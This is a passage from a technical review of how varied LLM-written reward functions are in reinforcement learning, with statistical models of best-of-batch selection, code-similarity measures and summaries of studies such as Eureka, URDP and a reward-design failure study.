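Here $\mu$ is the average score over all the prompts and source models that the designer might have used. $A$ is an offset that every candidate in the batch shares because they have the same prompt and source model, and $B_i$ is candidate $i$'s own deviation. The total variance of a score is $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the share due to the offset, so $A$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $B_i$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$.

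This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' statement that their samples are independent. Candidates from one prompt are independent given that prompt, but a prompt that leads the model towards a poor design makes them all worse, just as rolls of a loaded die are independent but share its bias. A single batch shows only the spread around its own offset, so a designer cannot estimate $\rho$ without also sampling from other prompts or models.

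The offset is the same for every candidate and moves the best one exactly as much as the worst:

$$\max_i S_i = \mu + A + \max_i B_i$$

On average $A$ is zero. If the deviations are normally distributed, each $B_i$ is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times a standard normal draw, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i S_i\right] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, derived the general link between equally correlated and independent draws. The integral for $m_K$, which Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives in a more general form, is

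$$m_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw falls below $x$. One of the $K$ draws lands at $x$ and the other $K-1$ land below it.

A table from the University of Washington lists $m_4$ as 1.03, $m_8$ as 1.42, $m_{16}$ as 1.77 and $m_{32}$ as 2.07. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* gives $m_3$ as 0.85. For 16 candidates at $\rho = 0.75$, the expected lead of the best candidate over the average is $0.5 \times 1.77\sigma = 0.88\sigma$. This is between the expected leads for three independent candidates ($0.85\sigma$) and four ($1.03\sigma$).

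| Share of variance due to the offset, $\rho$ | Expected lead of the best of 16 | Independent candidates with the same lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77σ | 16 |
| 0.25 | 1.53σ | Between 9 and 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.25σ | Between 5 and 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.88σ | Between 3 and 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.56σ | Just under 2 |

Enlarging the batch helps less than increasing variety. At $\rho = 0.75$, doubling the batch from 16 to 32 adds $0.15\sigma$. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.5 with 16 candidates adds $0.37\sigma$, a gain that would take nearly a hundred candidates at $\rho = 0.75$. Splitting the batch across prompts also helps. If the prompts have unrelated offsets, eight candidates from each of two prompts give a lead of about $1.2\sigma$, and four from each of four prompts give about $1.5\sigma$.

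Changing the prompt does not remove any offset that comes from the source model. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of model and prompt separately in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, though on a task far from reward code. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repetitions of each. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36%, particular pairings of model and prompt for 12%, and repetition for 11%. Draws from one model with one prompt therefore share 89% of the variance ($\rho = 0.89$), and the best of 16 has a lead of $0.57\sigma$. If each of the 16 draws used a different prompt to the same model, they would share only the model's 41%, and the lead would be $1.36\sigma$.

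For the number of ideas per answer, by contrast, the prompt accounted for 4% of the variance and repetition for 34%, so new prompts would raise the lead only from $1.03\sigma$ to $1.23\sigma$. $\rho$ therefore depends on the quantity scored as well as on the models, and neither of these figures is an estimate for reward functions.

### When a lower average pays

Methods that widen a batch often make the typical candidate worse. Suppose that a method lowers the average score by $\delta$ and changes the spread within the batch from $\sigma_1\sqrt{1-\rho_1}$ to $\sigma_2\sqrt{1-\rho_2}$. The expected best score rises if

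$$\delta < m_K\left(\sigma_2\sqrt{1-\rho_2} - \sigma_1\sqrt{1-\rho_1}\right)$$

With a single candidate, $m_1$ is zero, so variety does nothing to offset a loss of average quality. In larger batches, a method that lowers $\rho$ from 0.75 to 0.5 and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged can reduce average quality by up to $0.21\sigma$ with four candidates, or $0.37\sigma$ with 16, before the expected quality of the best candidate falls. If the method reduces average quality by $0.3\sigma$, the best candidate is expected to improve only in batches of nine or more. A role that tells the model to explore, and so produces candidates with a low mean quality and a high variance, may therefore do badly when tested on single answers and still be a good choice for a large batch.

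The calculation with 16 prompts assumes that the designer does not know in advance which ones are good. A designer who already knows that one prompt or model is much better than the rest gives up that advantage by spreading the batch evenly.

### Selection from noisy scores

So far the designer has seen the true scores. In practice each candidate usually gets one training run, and its measured score is $S_i$ plus noise. Write $\tau = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ for the real spread within the batch and $\nu$ for the standard deviation of the noise. The measured scores have a spread of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}$, so the winner's measured lead is on average $m_K\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}$. For normal distributions, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\nu^2)$ of any measured lead is on average real. The winner's true lead is therefore

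$$m_K\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}}$$

and the rest is luck. If the noise is as large as the real spread, half of the lead is luck. At $\rho = 0.75$ the winner of 16 then measures $1.25\sigma$ above average but is really only $0.62\sigma$ above it, which is what a designer would expect from two or three independent candidates with exact scores. In a batch of equivalent candidates that all train equally well, $\tau$ is zero and the whole lead is luck. The designer still sees a clear winner.

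Training each candidate more than once reduces the noise but leaves fewer runs for other candidates. With 16 runs in total and $\nu = \tau$, the true lead is $1.25\tau$ for 16 candidates with one run each, $1.16\tau$ for eight with two runs each, and $0.92\tau$ for four with four runs each. If the noise is three times the real spread ($\nu = 3\tau$), the figures are $0.56\tau$, $0.61\tau$ and $0.57\tau$, so two runs for each of eight candidates is slightly better. One run per candidate is a sensible default unless training is very noisy.

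Eureka replaces its best candidate only when a later one scores higher, and each score comes from a single run. A lucky score in the first round can therefore keep a better candidate from being selected in the fourth. Ma and colleagues trained each final reward function five more times before reporting its performance. These new runs prevent a lucky score from inflating the reported performance, but they can't recover a better candidate that the search has already discarded.

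*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves how large the overstatement can get when the noise need not be normal. For $M$ candidates with independent noise of total variance $V$, the winning score exceeds the true best score by at most $\sqrt{(M-1)/(2M)}\,\sqrt{V}$ on average. For 16 candidates, each with noise of standard deviation $\nu$, the bound is $2.74\nu$, while normal noise on 16 equally good candidates produces an average overstatement of $1.77\nu$.

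Scoring all the candidates under the same conditions reduces the problem. Viakhirev and colleagues simulated a choice among eight configurations of a language model using a total of 64 test questions. When each configuration answered eight questions of its own, the winner's score overstated the best true accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark by 18.9 percentage points. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.1 points. Part of this advantage comes from having 64 questions per configuration instead of eight, and a designer of reward functions cannot get that part because each reward function needs its own training runs. The designer can reuse the same random seeds, but this helps only if a given seed is lucky or unlucky for all the candidates alike.

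### Generation variance and training variance in one study

Wang and colleagues measured both sources of variation in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. For a task score $J$ and a generated reward function $f$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(J) = \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J\mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(J\mid f)\big]$$

The first term is generation variance, which measures how much reward functions differ after averaging over randomness in training. The second is training variance, which measures how much runs on the same function differ. For candidates from one prompt, these correspond to $\tau^2$ and $\nu^2$.

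Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward functions at a temperature of 0.4, and PPO trained the policies. In the grid task DoorKey-8×8, an agent with a limited view has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The standard deviation of success rates was 0.3 percentage points for one reward function trained with ten seeds, and 47.5 points for ten reward functions trained with one seed. The first figure depends heavily on the reward function chosen, because a function whose policies nearly always succeed leaves little room for variation.

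A crossed design avoids that weakness. Wang and colleagues took five reward functions and five seeds per task and trained all 25 combinations. They estimated the generation variance as

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{gen}} = \frac{MS_{\text{gen}} - MS_{\text{err}}}{5}$$

where $MS_{\text{gen}}$ measures how far the five functions' averages differ and $MS_{\text{err}}$ measures the variation that neither the function nor the seed explains. They did the same for the seeds and set negative estimates to zero. The brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals, in per cent:

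| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (grid) | 96.0% [66.4, 100] | 0% [0, 13.4] | 4.0% [0, 25.6] |
| KeyCorridor (grid) | 50.2% [0, 89.8] | 0% [0, 51.1] | 49.8% [6.3, 94.4] |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19.3% [0, 69.8] | 23.4% [0, 100] | 57.3% [0, 85.5] |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7.3% [0, 62.9] | 30.1% [0, 80.7] | 62.6% [12.8, 93.2] |

If each candidate gets its own seed, the formula for noisy selection and these point estimates imply that luck accounts for 4% of the winner's lead on DoorKey-8×8, 50% on KeyCorridor, 81% on Reacher and 93% on Hopper. Training all candidates with the same seed would remove the seed's common effect and lower the last two figures to about 75% and 90%. The larger problem is the residual, which mixes pure chance with cases in which a particular function happens to suit a particular seed. One run per combination is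 not enough to separate the two.

Only the DoorKey-8×8 result is reasonably firm, since the other intervals for the reward function's share all start at zero. Training is also noisy on some grid tasks, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's wall task showed. The contrast with continuous control is still plausible. On Hopper, an agent trained for 1,600 episodes on the environment's ordinary reward reached a return of 882, compared with 525 when the same total number of episodes was divided among repeatedly revised reward functions.

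The study's results also provide a rough check of the best-of-K formula. Single reward functions succeeded on average in 58.3% of DoorKey-8×8 episodes, 31.2% of KeyCorridor episodes and 15.8% of episodes in a third grid task, UnlockPickup, with standard deviations of 47.3, 37.1 and 7.8 points. The formula puts the best of three 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 98%, 63% and 22%. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, which chose among three candidates using short trial runs, the success rates were 92.3%, 60.1% and 24.3%. A normal distribution fits DoorKey-8×8 poorly because most functions either work or fail. If each function instead has a 58.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is $1-(1-0.583)^3 = 92.7\%$, close to the observed 92.3%.

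An audit of failed reward functions found two recurring faults and a rarer one, but gave no counts. The first is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey-8×8 function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The second is the misread interface described earlier. The rarer fault is a bonus too small to guide the agent.

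Wang and colleagues fed such diagnoses back to the language model for up to three rounds of revision. Success rose to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 86.7% on KeyCorridor. It was 68.6% and 11.5% with only the numerical results as feedback, and 87.6% and 70.7% with the numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes but no diagnosis of the particular candidate. Much of the gain therefore came from general advice that could have been in the first prompt. In the theoretical model, such advice raises the offset. When first attempts got the same advice and a full description of the interface, revision showed no statistically clear benefit in any of six comparisons across three source models and two tasks. The diagnoses did harm on locomotion tasks, which have no success criterion. The software recorded a success rate of zero for these tasks, reported reward hacking in every round and led the language model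 to remove useful components.

Selecting the best of a few candidates did about as well as diagnostic revision. In this control, Haiku wrote two candidates, a short training run tested each, and Haiku then revised the better one twice using only the numbers. The best of the four received full training. The number of model calls and training episodes matched the maximum for diagnostic revision. Selection reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, against 94.6% for diagnostic revision, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 46.5%. With ten paired runs per task, either difference could be due to chance.

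### Where the model breaks

The formula assumes normally distributed scores with no ceiling, but these scores cannot exceed 100%. With the full interface description, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempts at DoorKey-8×8 averaged 99.5%, so variety could add almost nothing. On KeyCorridor, the same model averaged 62.7% with a standard deviation of 39.9 points, so variety could add much more.

Rare successes cause the opposite error. If only one candidate in fifty contains the idea that solves a task, a batch of 16 has a 28% chance of including at least one such candidate. A prompt that doubles the rate to one in twenty-five raises the batch's chance to 48% but hardly changes the average score. The designer should then estimate the chance of a success directly, because the mean and standard deviation of a small sample probably won't reflect it.

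The model also assumes that all candidates are equally correlated, whereas a real batch may contain several clusters of near-copies. A designer might make $\rho$ negative by showing the language model its earlier candidates and asking for something unlike them. This can help only slightly in a large batch, because equal correlations among $K$ candidates cannot fall below $-1/(K-1)$. At a fixed $\sigma$, moving from independence to this limit raises the lead from $1.77\sigma$ to $1.82\sigma$ for 16 candidates, and from $0.56\sigma$ to $0.80\sigma$ for two.

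Finally, the formula covers only one round and uses one score per candidate. Two policies with the same score count as no variety, even if they behave quite differently. A low-scoring candidate with a new idea counts for nothing, so the formula undervalues it if the next round could build on that idea.

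## What the code and the records of reward-design runs show

A designer would like to know how varied a batch of reward functions is before training, when only the code exists. Several measures compare code directly, from counting changed characters to asking a language model whether two designs share an idea. All of them can give wrong results even on candidates as simple as the cart's, and published logs of real reward-design runs contain the same kind of error.

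### From characters to ideas

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Turning A into C takes three insertions, because `-d_next` becomes `d - d_next`. Turning A into D takes 14, and turning A into B takes at least 62, because B is 62 characters longer. Edit distance therefore puts A much further from B, which is equivalent to it, than from D, which is not. The distance can also be small when two functions differ as much as possible. Deleting A's minus sign changes only one character, but the function then rewards the cart for driving away from the goal.

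Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens (names, numbers and symbols) that two programs share, divided by the number that occur in either. A and C contain the same 12 tokens, because `d` already appears in A's list of inputs, so their overlap is 1. The measure ignores layout and order, so `d - d_next` and `d_next - d` also have an overlap of 1, although one rewards approach and the other rewards retreat.

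A syntax tree represents the structure of a program, with each operation as a node and its operands below it. Programs that differ only in spacing or comments have the same tree, and the comparison can also ignore names. *RTLSeek* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to descriptions of digital circuits written by a language model. It compares two trees node by node, checking type, attributes and position, so circuits that differ only in whether a signal is named "p" or "q" count as one design. During training, the model's reward increases with the number of distinct working designs it writes.

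A comparison of reward code should ignore the local names that the model invents, such as `weight`, but keep the names of inputs, which refer to particular quantities in the environment. If it ignored all names, it would treat a reward for reducing distance, `d - d_next`, as identical to a reward for reducing speed, `v - v_next`. Even when only local names are ignored, A and B count as different, because B's tree contains two assignments and a multiplication that A's lacks.

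An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so it may match `gap` with `d` when both stand for a distance. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) checked such a measure against human judgement, though on teaching tasks rather than code. It turned the similarities among 50 tasks into a Vendi score, the effective number of kinds. The useful tasks from a prompting method designed to increase variety scored about 12, and experts sorted them into about 16 clusters. Those from ordinary step-by-step prompting scored about 8, and experts found about 9 clusters. The score ranked the two methods as the experts did but gave lower counts. Reward code is probably harder to judge this way, because changing one number can change what a reward function teaches, whereas a teacher would hardly call an exercise new for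 that reason.

The next measure lists what each candidate rewards or penalises and compares the lists. A and B contain only distance from the goal, C contains only progress towards the goal, and D contains distance and speed. If overlap is again the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, A and B correctly score 1. But A and D score one half, although D keeps the cart shuttling at the goal, and A and C score 0, although they are equivalent when episodes never end. The scores also depend on how the components are labelled. If both `-d_next` and `d - d_next` were labelled "distance", A and C would score 1.

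| Pair | Character edits | Token overlap | Component overlap | What a perfect learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | At least 62 | 0.30 | 1 | Parks under both |
| A and C | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | Parks under both |
| A and D | 14 | 0.86 | 0.5 | Parks under A, shuttles under D |
| D and D with a speed coefficient of 0.4 | 6 | 0.88 | 1 | Shuttles under D, parks with 0.4 |
| A and A without its minus sign | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | Parks under A, drives away without the sign |

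A designer can also ask a language model whether two candidates share an idea. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) does this for answers to general prompts. It treats two answers as functionally equivalent if a user who had seen one would find the other redundant, and adjusts this definition by task type. It then uses the pairwise verdicts to group the answers. A batch of 16 candidates has 120 pairs to judge, and the verdicts need not be consistent. Given many versions of D with gradually increasing speed bonuses, a judge might match each version with the next but not the first with the last. The wording of the question also matters. A capable model asked whether A and C rank policies alike could work through the algebra, but only if the prompt also specified when an episode ends.

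A model's stated ideas can be checked against what its programs do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, train a model to solve optimisation problems such as finding a short route through many cities. The model labels each program with one of three strategies: calling a solver, using an exact algorithm or searching by rules of thumb. Automatic checks reject programs whose code contradicts the label. Within each strategy, the software then clusters the successful programs by running time, treating a difference in time as a sign that they work differently. Running time would be of little use for comparing reward functions, because A takes as long to compute with its minus sign as without it. A similar check on reward functions would have to examine the policies trained with them.

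### URDP: a score for rare components

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, use code measures to decide which reward functions to train. They ran the Eureka procedure with the model DeepSeek-V3 and found what they call "pseudo-diversity" within single batches. In one batch, samples 9 and 15 both rewarded a four-legged robot, the Ant, for running forward. Their main terms have different names, `forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`, but both rewards compute forward speed minus 0.01 times the sum of the squared actions, and both scored 2.012. In another batch, two differently worded rewards for turning an object to a target orientation each scored 0.059. Training is usually noisy, so the matching scores probably mean the runs in each pair also used the same random seed.

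Their own procedure, URDP, divides the work. The language model chooses the reward components, and a numerical optimiser sets the coefficients. Before any training, the software gives each component $r$ the score

$$U(r) = 1 - \frac{n(r)}{K}$$

where $n(r)$ is the number of candidates in the batch that contain a matching component. Two components match if their similarity exceeds 0.95 on either of two measures, a text comparison with Python's SequenceMatcher or an embedding comparison with a model called BGE-M3. Yang and colleagues call $U$ uncertainty, but what it measures is rarity.

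Suppose that a batch of $K = 16$ candidates for a running robot has this make-up:

- Nine candidates reward forward speed and penalise large actions.
- Four reward forward speed alone.
- Two reward speed, penalise large actions and reward an upright body.
- One has those three components and also rewards even steps.

All 16 candidates reward speed ($U = 0$). The action penalty occurs in 12 ($U = 0.25$), the posture reward in three ($U = 0.81$), and the reward for even steps in one ($U = 0.94$). Yang and colleagues treat a component as highly uncertain when $U$ exceeds 0.9. In a batch of 16, only a component that occurs in a single candidate exceeds this threshold, because one that occurs in two has $U = 0.875$.

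The software also groups whole reward functions whose similarity is above 0.95, keeps one at random from each group and discards the rest. If the wording within each of the four groups above is similar enough, four of the 16 candidates remain. This saves fewer than 12 training runs, because the optimiser may train each remaining candidate several times with different coefficients. According to the text, candidates with rare components get more of these runs, but the printed algorithm divides the number of runs by the rarity score, which would give them fewer.

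The text comparison would merge several pairs of cart candidates. SequenceMatcher gives a similarity of 0.97 for A and C, 0.96 for D and its version with a coefficient of 0.4, and 0.99 for A and A without its minus sign. Merging A and C avoids a run on an equivalent reward. Merging the two versions of D does less harm in URDP than it would in Eureka, because URDP's optimiser then searches over coefficients. Merging a reward with its opposite is an error, and it is more likely with longer functions, where a single sign is a smaller part of the text. A and B have a text similarity of at most 0.63, so only the embedding model could match them.

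### What the screening saved

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 simulated robot tasks from three collections: nine from Isaac, 20 two-handed manipulation tasks from Dexterity and six from ManiSkill2. When both procedures were run for peak performance, URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka and 46.6% as many rounds of calls to the language model. The 52.4% comes from adding up the average for each collection, so a ManiSkill2 task counts more than three times as much as a Dexterity task. If all 35 tasks count equally, the published figures give about 60%. The ratio of training runs also varied greatly from task to task. For lifting a cube, URDP used 15 training runs and Eureka used 96. For making a humanoid run, URDP used 52 and Eureka used 16, though URDP reached a higher score.

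These percentages do not measure how many of Eureka's candidates were duplicates, because URDP also saved runs by choosing coefficients through numerical optimisation instead of leaving them to the language model. When Yang and colleagues switched off only the screening, the procedure needed more runs to reach comparable results, which is evidence that the screening itself saves runs. In a separate test on the Isaac tasks, their optimiser matched or beat a standard one with 80% of the runs.

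With the same number of runs as Eureka, URDP raised the average success rate from 46.6% to 67.5% on Dexterity and from 44.9% to 79.2% on ManiSkill2. On Isaac, it raised the average human-normalised score from 1.61 to 3.42, where 0 is the result of training directly on the task score and 1 is the result of training on the human-written reward. Much of that gain comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the score rose from 4.8 to 17.1. Without that task, the average rose from about 1.2 to about 1.65.

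Yang and colleagues then removed the rare components ($U$ above 0.9) from finished reward functions and trained again. Performance fell by 19%, 83% and 51% in the three cases they report. Some components that only one candidate in a batch contains are therefore useful, and a designer who kept only the components that most candidates share would have lost them. The test does not show that rare components are better than common ones, because removing any component upsets the balance among the rest, and Yang and colleagues did not remove common components for comparison. The tested components also came from reward functions that had already done well. Rare components from failed candidates might have been useless or harmful.

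### When only the coefficients change

The same study reports that, as Eureka revised its rewards from round to round, performance got worse in 23% of the Isaac tasks. In 75% of those cases, the language model had changed only numerical settings, not the reward components. In one task, the model kept returning to a small set of values and made no further progress. For URDP, the rate at which performance got worse was 1%. The percentages probably refer to runs or rounds, since there are only nine Isaac tasks and 1% cannot be a share of nine.

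Eureka's prompt includes only the best reward function from the latest round, even when an earlier round produced a better one, so one bad round can give all later rounds a worse starting point.

In one log, for a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, the score fell sharply after a change of numbers in the reward code. The human-normalised scores over four rounds were 2.273, 0.412, 0.032 and 0.127. The code has the same two components throughout. The first is forward speed times a coefficient that went from 1.0 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. The second gives each robot up to 1 for moving at the average speed of all the copies in the simulation, so if they all stand still, they all collect the full bonus. The scores probably fell because the robots had little to gain from running once the reward for speed was cut to a tenth.

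These four humanoid reward functions count as one design if they are compared by their sets of components, yet the best scored about 70 times as high as the worst. The two Ant rewards, by contrast, have different names but identical calculations, so a designer who counted names would overestimate the variety of that batch.

Changing coefficients does not always have such an effect. In a log for a robot hand that turns an object, the reward functions from four successive rounds multiplied the same two terms and differed only in the numbers inside them. One setting was 5, 10, 10 and then 50, and the scores were 1.045, 0.898, 1.019 and 0.955. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of this size may be noise, and the language model may have been reacting to it. With URDP on the same task, optimising the coefficients raised the score from 0.929 to 1.165. A new design that rewarded the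 object's rotation speed then scored 1.583, and optimising its coefficients raised the score to 1.882. In this example, the new components raised the score more than either round of tuning.

### Rewards unlike the human ones

In the original Eureka study, Ma and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had merely restated human rewards, which was possible because many of the Isaac tasks are well known in research. For each training run on a Eureka reward, they collected all the steps the agent had taken, computed the Eureka reward and the human reward for each step, and correlated the two.

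Most of the correlations were weak, and most of the weakly correlated rewards beat the human ones. The average correlation tended to fall as tasks became harder. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from the optimum on hard tasks, which leaves more room for rewards that are different and better. A few correlations were negative. One reward for opening a cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward and a human-normalised score of 11.98. Another, for turning an object in a hand, had a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45.

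Ma and colleagues take the negative cases as signs of design principles that run against human intuition. The second example gives some reason for caution, because part of the reward's novelty comes from an error in the rotation arithmetic. The error means that the rotation term can be as high when the object is half a turn from the target as when it is in place, though the policy still did well.

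Some of the apparent novelty may also be shaping, which plain correlation wrongly counts as a difference, as with A and C. EPIC avoids this error. In tests on hand-written rewards, Gleave and colleagues found that the estimated EPIC distance between equivalent rewards written differently was below 0.001.

Novelty compared with a human reward says little about the spread within a batch. Sixteen copies of one unusual reward would all correlate weakly with the human reward, and the batch would still contain only one design. More generally, if two candidates each have a correlation of $r$ with the human reward on the same steps, their correlation $\rho$ with each other can lie anywhere in the range

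$$2r^2 - 1 \le \rho \le 1$$

At $r = 0.1$ this range runs from −0.98 to 1, so the two candidates may be nearly opposite or identical. At $r = 0.9$ it runs from 0.62 to 1. Strong correlations with a human reward would therefore limit the variety of a batch, but Ma and colleagues mostly found weak ones, which hardly limit it. They also computed each reward's correlation on a different set of steps, which makes comparisons among candidates even less certain. Correlating the 16 candidates with one another on shared steps would have measured their variety more directly.

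### Does agreement mean understanding?

Researchers disagree about what repeated designs mean. Yang and colleagues start from self-consistency, the idea that an answer is more trustworthy if a model keeps producing it. They argue that a model that writes nearly the same reward even when asked for variety has good knowledge of the task, and that its output needs little refinement. Widely differing rewards suggest uncertainty about the task. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this repetition as a defect. It calls Eureka's candidates "homogeneous" and attributes this to a procedure that sends one undifferentiated prompt and leaves variety to chance.

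Self-consistency works best where there is one right answer, as in arithmetic, because correct calculations agree while mistakes tend to differ. Eureka's results suggest that a reward design task can have many good answers, so a model could understand the task perfectly and still write 16 different rewards. Rewards may also agree because the model has seen similar code many times and repeats it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes some standard locomotion rewards that add forward speed to a bonus for staying up and subtract a penalty for control effort. The two duplicate Ant rewards contain the forward speed and control effort terms. A repeated reward like this may be sound, but the repetition makes the batch less diverse.

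URDP treats agreement partly as a sign that it should try something different, not only as a reason for confidence. Its feedback prompt instructs the language model to keep components with high rarity scores and remove those with low ones. If the scores in a batch hardly differ, the prompt recommends ending the current line of refinement and trying new combinations.

Comparing agreement with task scores across many batches would help show whether agreement reflects understanding. If it does, batches with more repeated designs should score higher on average, at least on tasks of similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues compare rarity with novelty but do not report this comparison. Their duplicates include a pair that scored 2.012 and a pair that scored 0.059, whereas the other published rewards for turning an object scored around 1. The second pair shows that the model can repeat a bad design,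 so agreement doesn't guarantee quality, but two pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

The dispute makes little difference to screening, since an exact duplicate adds little whatever caused it. It matters more when a designer is deciding whether to ask for more variety. Asking will mostly produce worse candidates if the repeated design is the right one, but it may produce better ones if the design is just one the model tends to write.

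### What the logs leave open

Task scores cannot show how many kinds of behaviour a batch produced. The DoorKey-8×8 success rates in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* vary widely, but they measure only how often agents completed the task. An agent that walks in circles and one that never picks up the key would both score near zero. Similar high scores can also come from different ways of doing the task.

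It also matters when the score is measured. *RHyVE* compares candidate rewards by copying a partly trained policy and training each copy briefly on a different candidate. In a cabinet-opening task, the comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense beginner's reward early on, and a different candidate won later. In two pools of rewards written by language models, the winner changed at rates of 0.875 and 0.5, over eight runs each. A reward that differs from the others can therefore be useful early in training even if its final score is low. In a test with hand-structured rewards, training first on the beginner's reward and then switching to one closer to the task gave a final success rate of 0.163, compared with 0.022 for using the second reward throughout.

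No published study appears to have drawn a batch of reward functions from one prompt for one fixed task, trained a policy on each and counted the distinct behaviours. The closest work, which has other aims, is *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026). It used a language model, instructed to pick settings that would lead to diverse policies, to choose a set of coefficient settings for one environment. It measured diversity by taking each coefficient's standard deviation across the set and averaging the results, which gave 3.06 for the model's choices. When the settings were chosen randomly, the trained policies' scores clustered in three areas, which suggests a few kinds of outcome but does not identify them.

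The spread in coefficients doesn't reliably indicate the spread in behaviour. Raising the coefficient of the cart's speed bonus from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the best policy from parking to shuttling, but raising it further to 60 leaves the best policy the same.

*PopGen* (2026) examines behaviour more directly. A language model first describes different ways a partner might act in a cooperative task. In one version it then writes each partner's policy as code, and in the other it writes a reward function on which an agent is trained. Both versions start from the same descriptions, so any difference comes from the second step. The scripted partners followed their descriptions with an average adherence score of 0.66, and the partners trained on reward functions followed theirs less well. Different descriptions therefore did not reliably lead to different behaviour after training. The experiment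 does not show how many behaviours an ordinary batch of reward functions contains, because it aimed for different behaviours from the start, whereas Eureka aims for good performance on one task.

Some of the material for such a count already exists. The supplementary release of *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes the generated reward functions, the prompts and the logs for each seed, so other researchers can repeat the training without calling a language model. They would still have to record what the policies do in each state, because success rates alone would not distinguish between different failures.

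## Experiments on program code in general: convergence and the effect of temperature

Hardly any study of reward design changes one setting at a time, so the studies' logs rarely show the effect of temperature alone. Researchers have run such controlled experiments on ordinary programs, mostly solutions to programming-contest problems, because test cases can check thousands of programs automatically.

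These results apply only partly to reward functions. A contest problem has a right answer, so correct solutions normally return the same outputs and differ only in method. One might sort a list first while another searches it repeatedly. This variety doesn't matter in reward code, because two functions that always return the same rewards train an agent in the same way. Contest solutions can therefore show whether a model keeps returning to one idea, but not how many different rewards it would write. The tests also remove wrong programs before anyone measures variety, whereas a designer can judge a reward function that runs only by training a policy with it and measuring that policy's task score.

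### What temperature does to a program

For each possible next token $i$, a language model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result. Suppose that, partway through a reward function, the model gives 70% to a token that begins a distance term, 25% to one that begins a speed term and 5% to a variable that does not exist:

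| Next token | $T = 0.4$ | $T = 1.0$ | $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance term | 92.8% | 70% | 59.7% |
| Speed term | 7.1% | 25% | 30.0% |
| Variable that does not exist | 0.1% | 5% | 10.3% |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 makes the speed term a fifth more likely and the error twice as likely. A higher temperature always increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest proportion, and in code many of those tokens are mistakes.

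The chance of at least one mistake grows with the length of a program. Suppose a model writes a function of 200 tokens, and at every step it gives 99.9% probability to the right token and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over 100 tokens that would break the code. At $T = 1$, 82% of such functions contain no mistakes. At $T = 1.5$, the chance of a mistake rises to 4.4% per step, and only about one function in 9,000 contains none.

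Most experiments limit this damage with top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. In the 200-token example, $p = 0.95$ removes all the bad tokens even at $T = 1.5$. But the same rule also removes rare designs. If the usual design starts with a token with a probability above 95%, no other design can appear.

Even without top-p, temperature tends to change names and coefficients more than the design. Suppose that writing a reward function involves one choice of design, where the usual option has a probability of 99.5%, and 20 choices of name or coefficient, where the usual option has a probability of 80%. A function contains four unusual names or coefficients on average at $T = 1$, and 5.7 at $T = 1.5$. The share of functions with the rarer design rises from 0.5% to 2.9%. At $T = 1.5$, 63% of batches of 16 would therefore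 still contain only the usual design, although the text of nearly every candidate would be different. The model also tends to choose the design early, in an opening comment or the first reward component, and then writes the rest to fit.

### Models return to a few solutions

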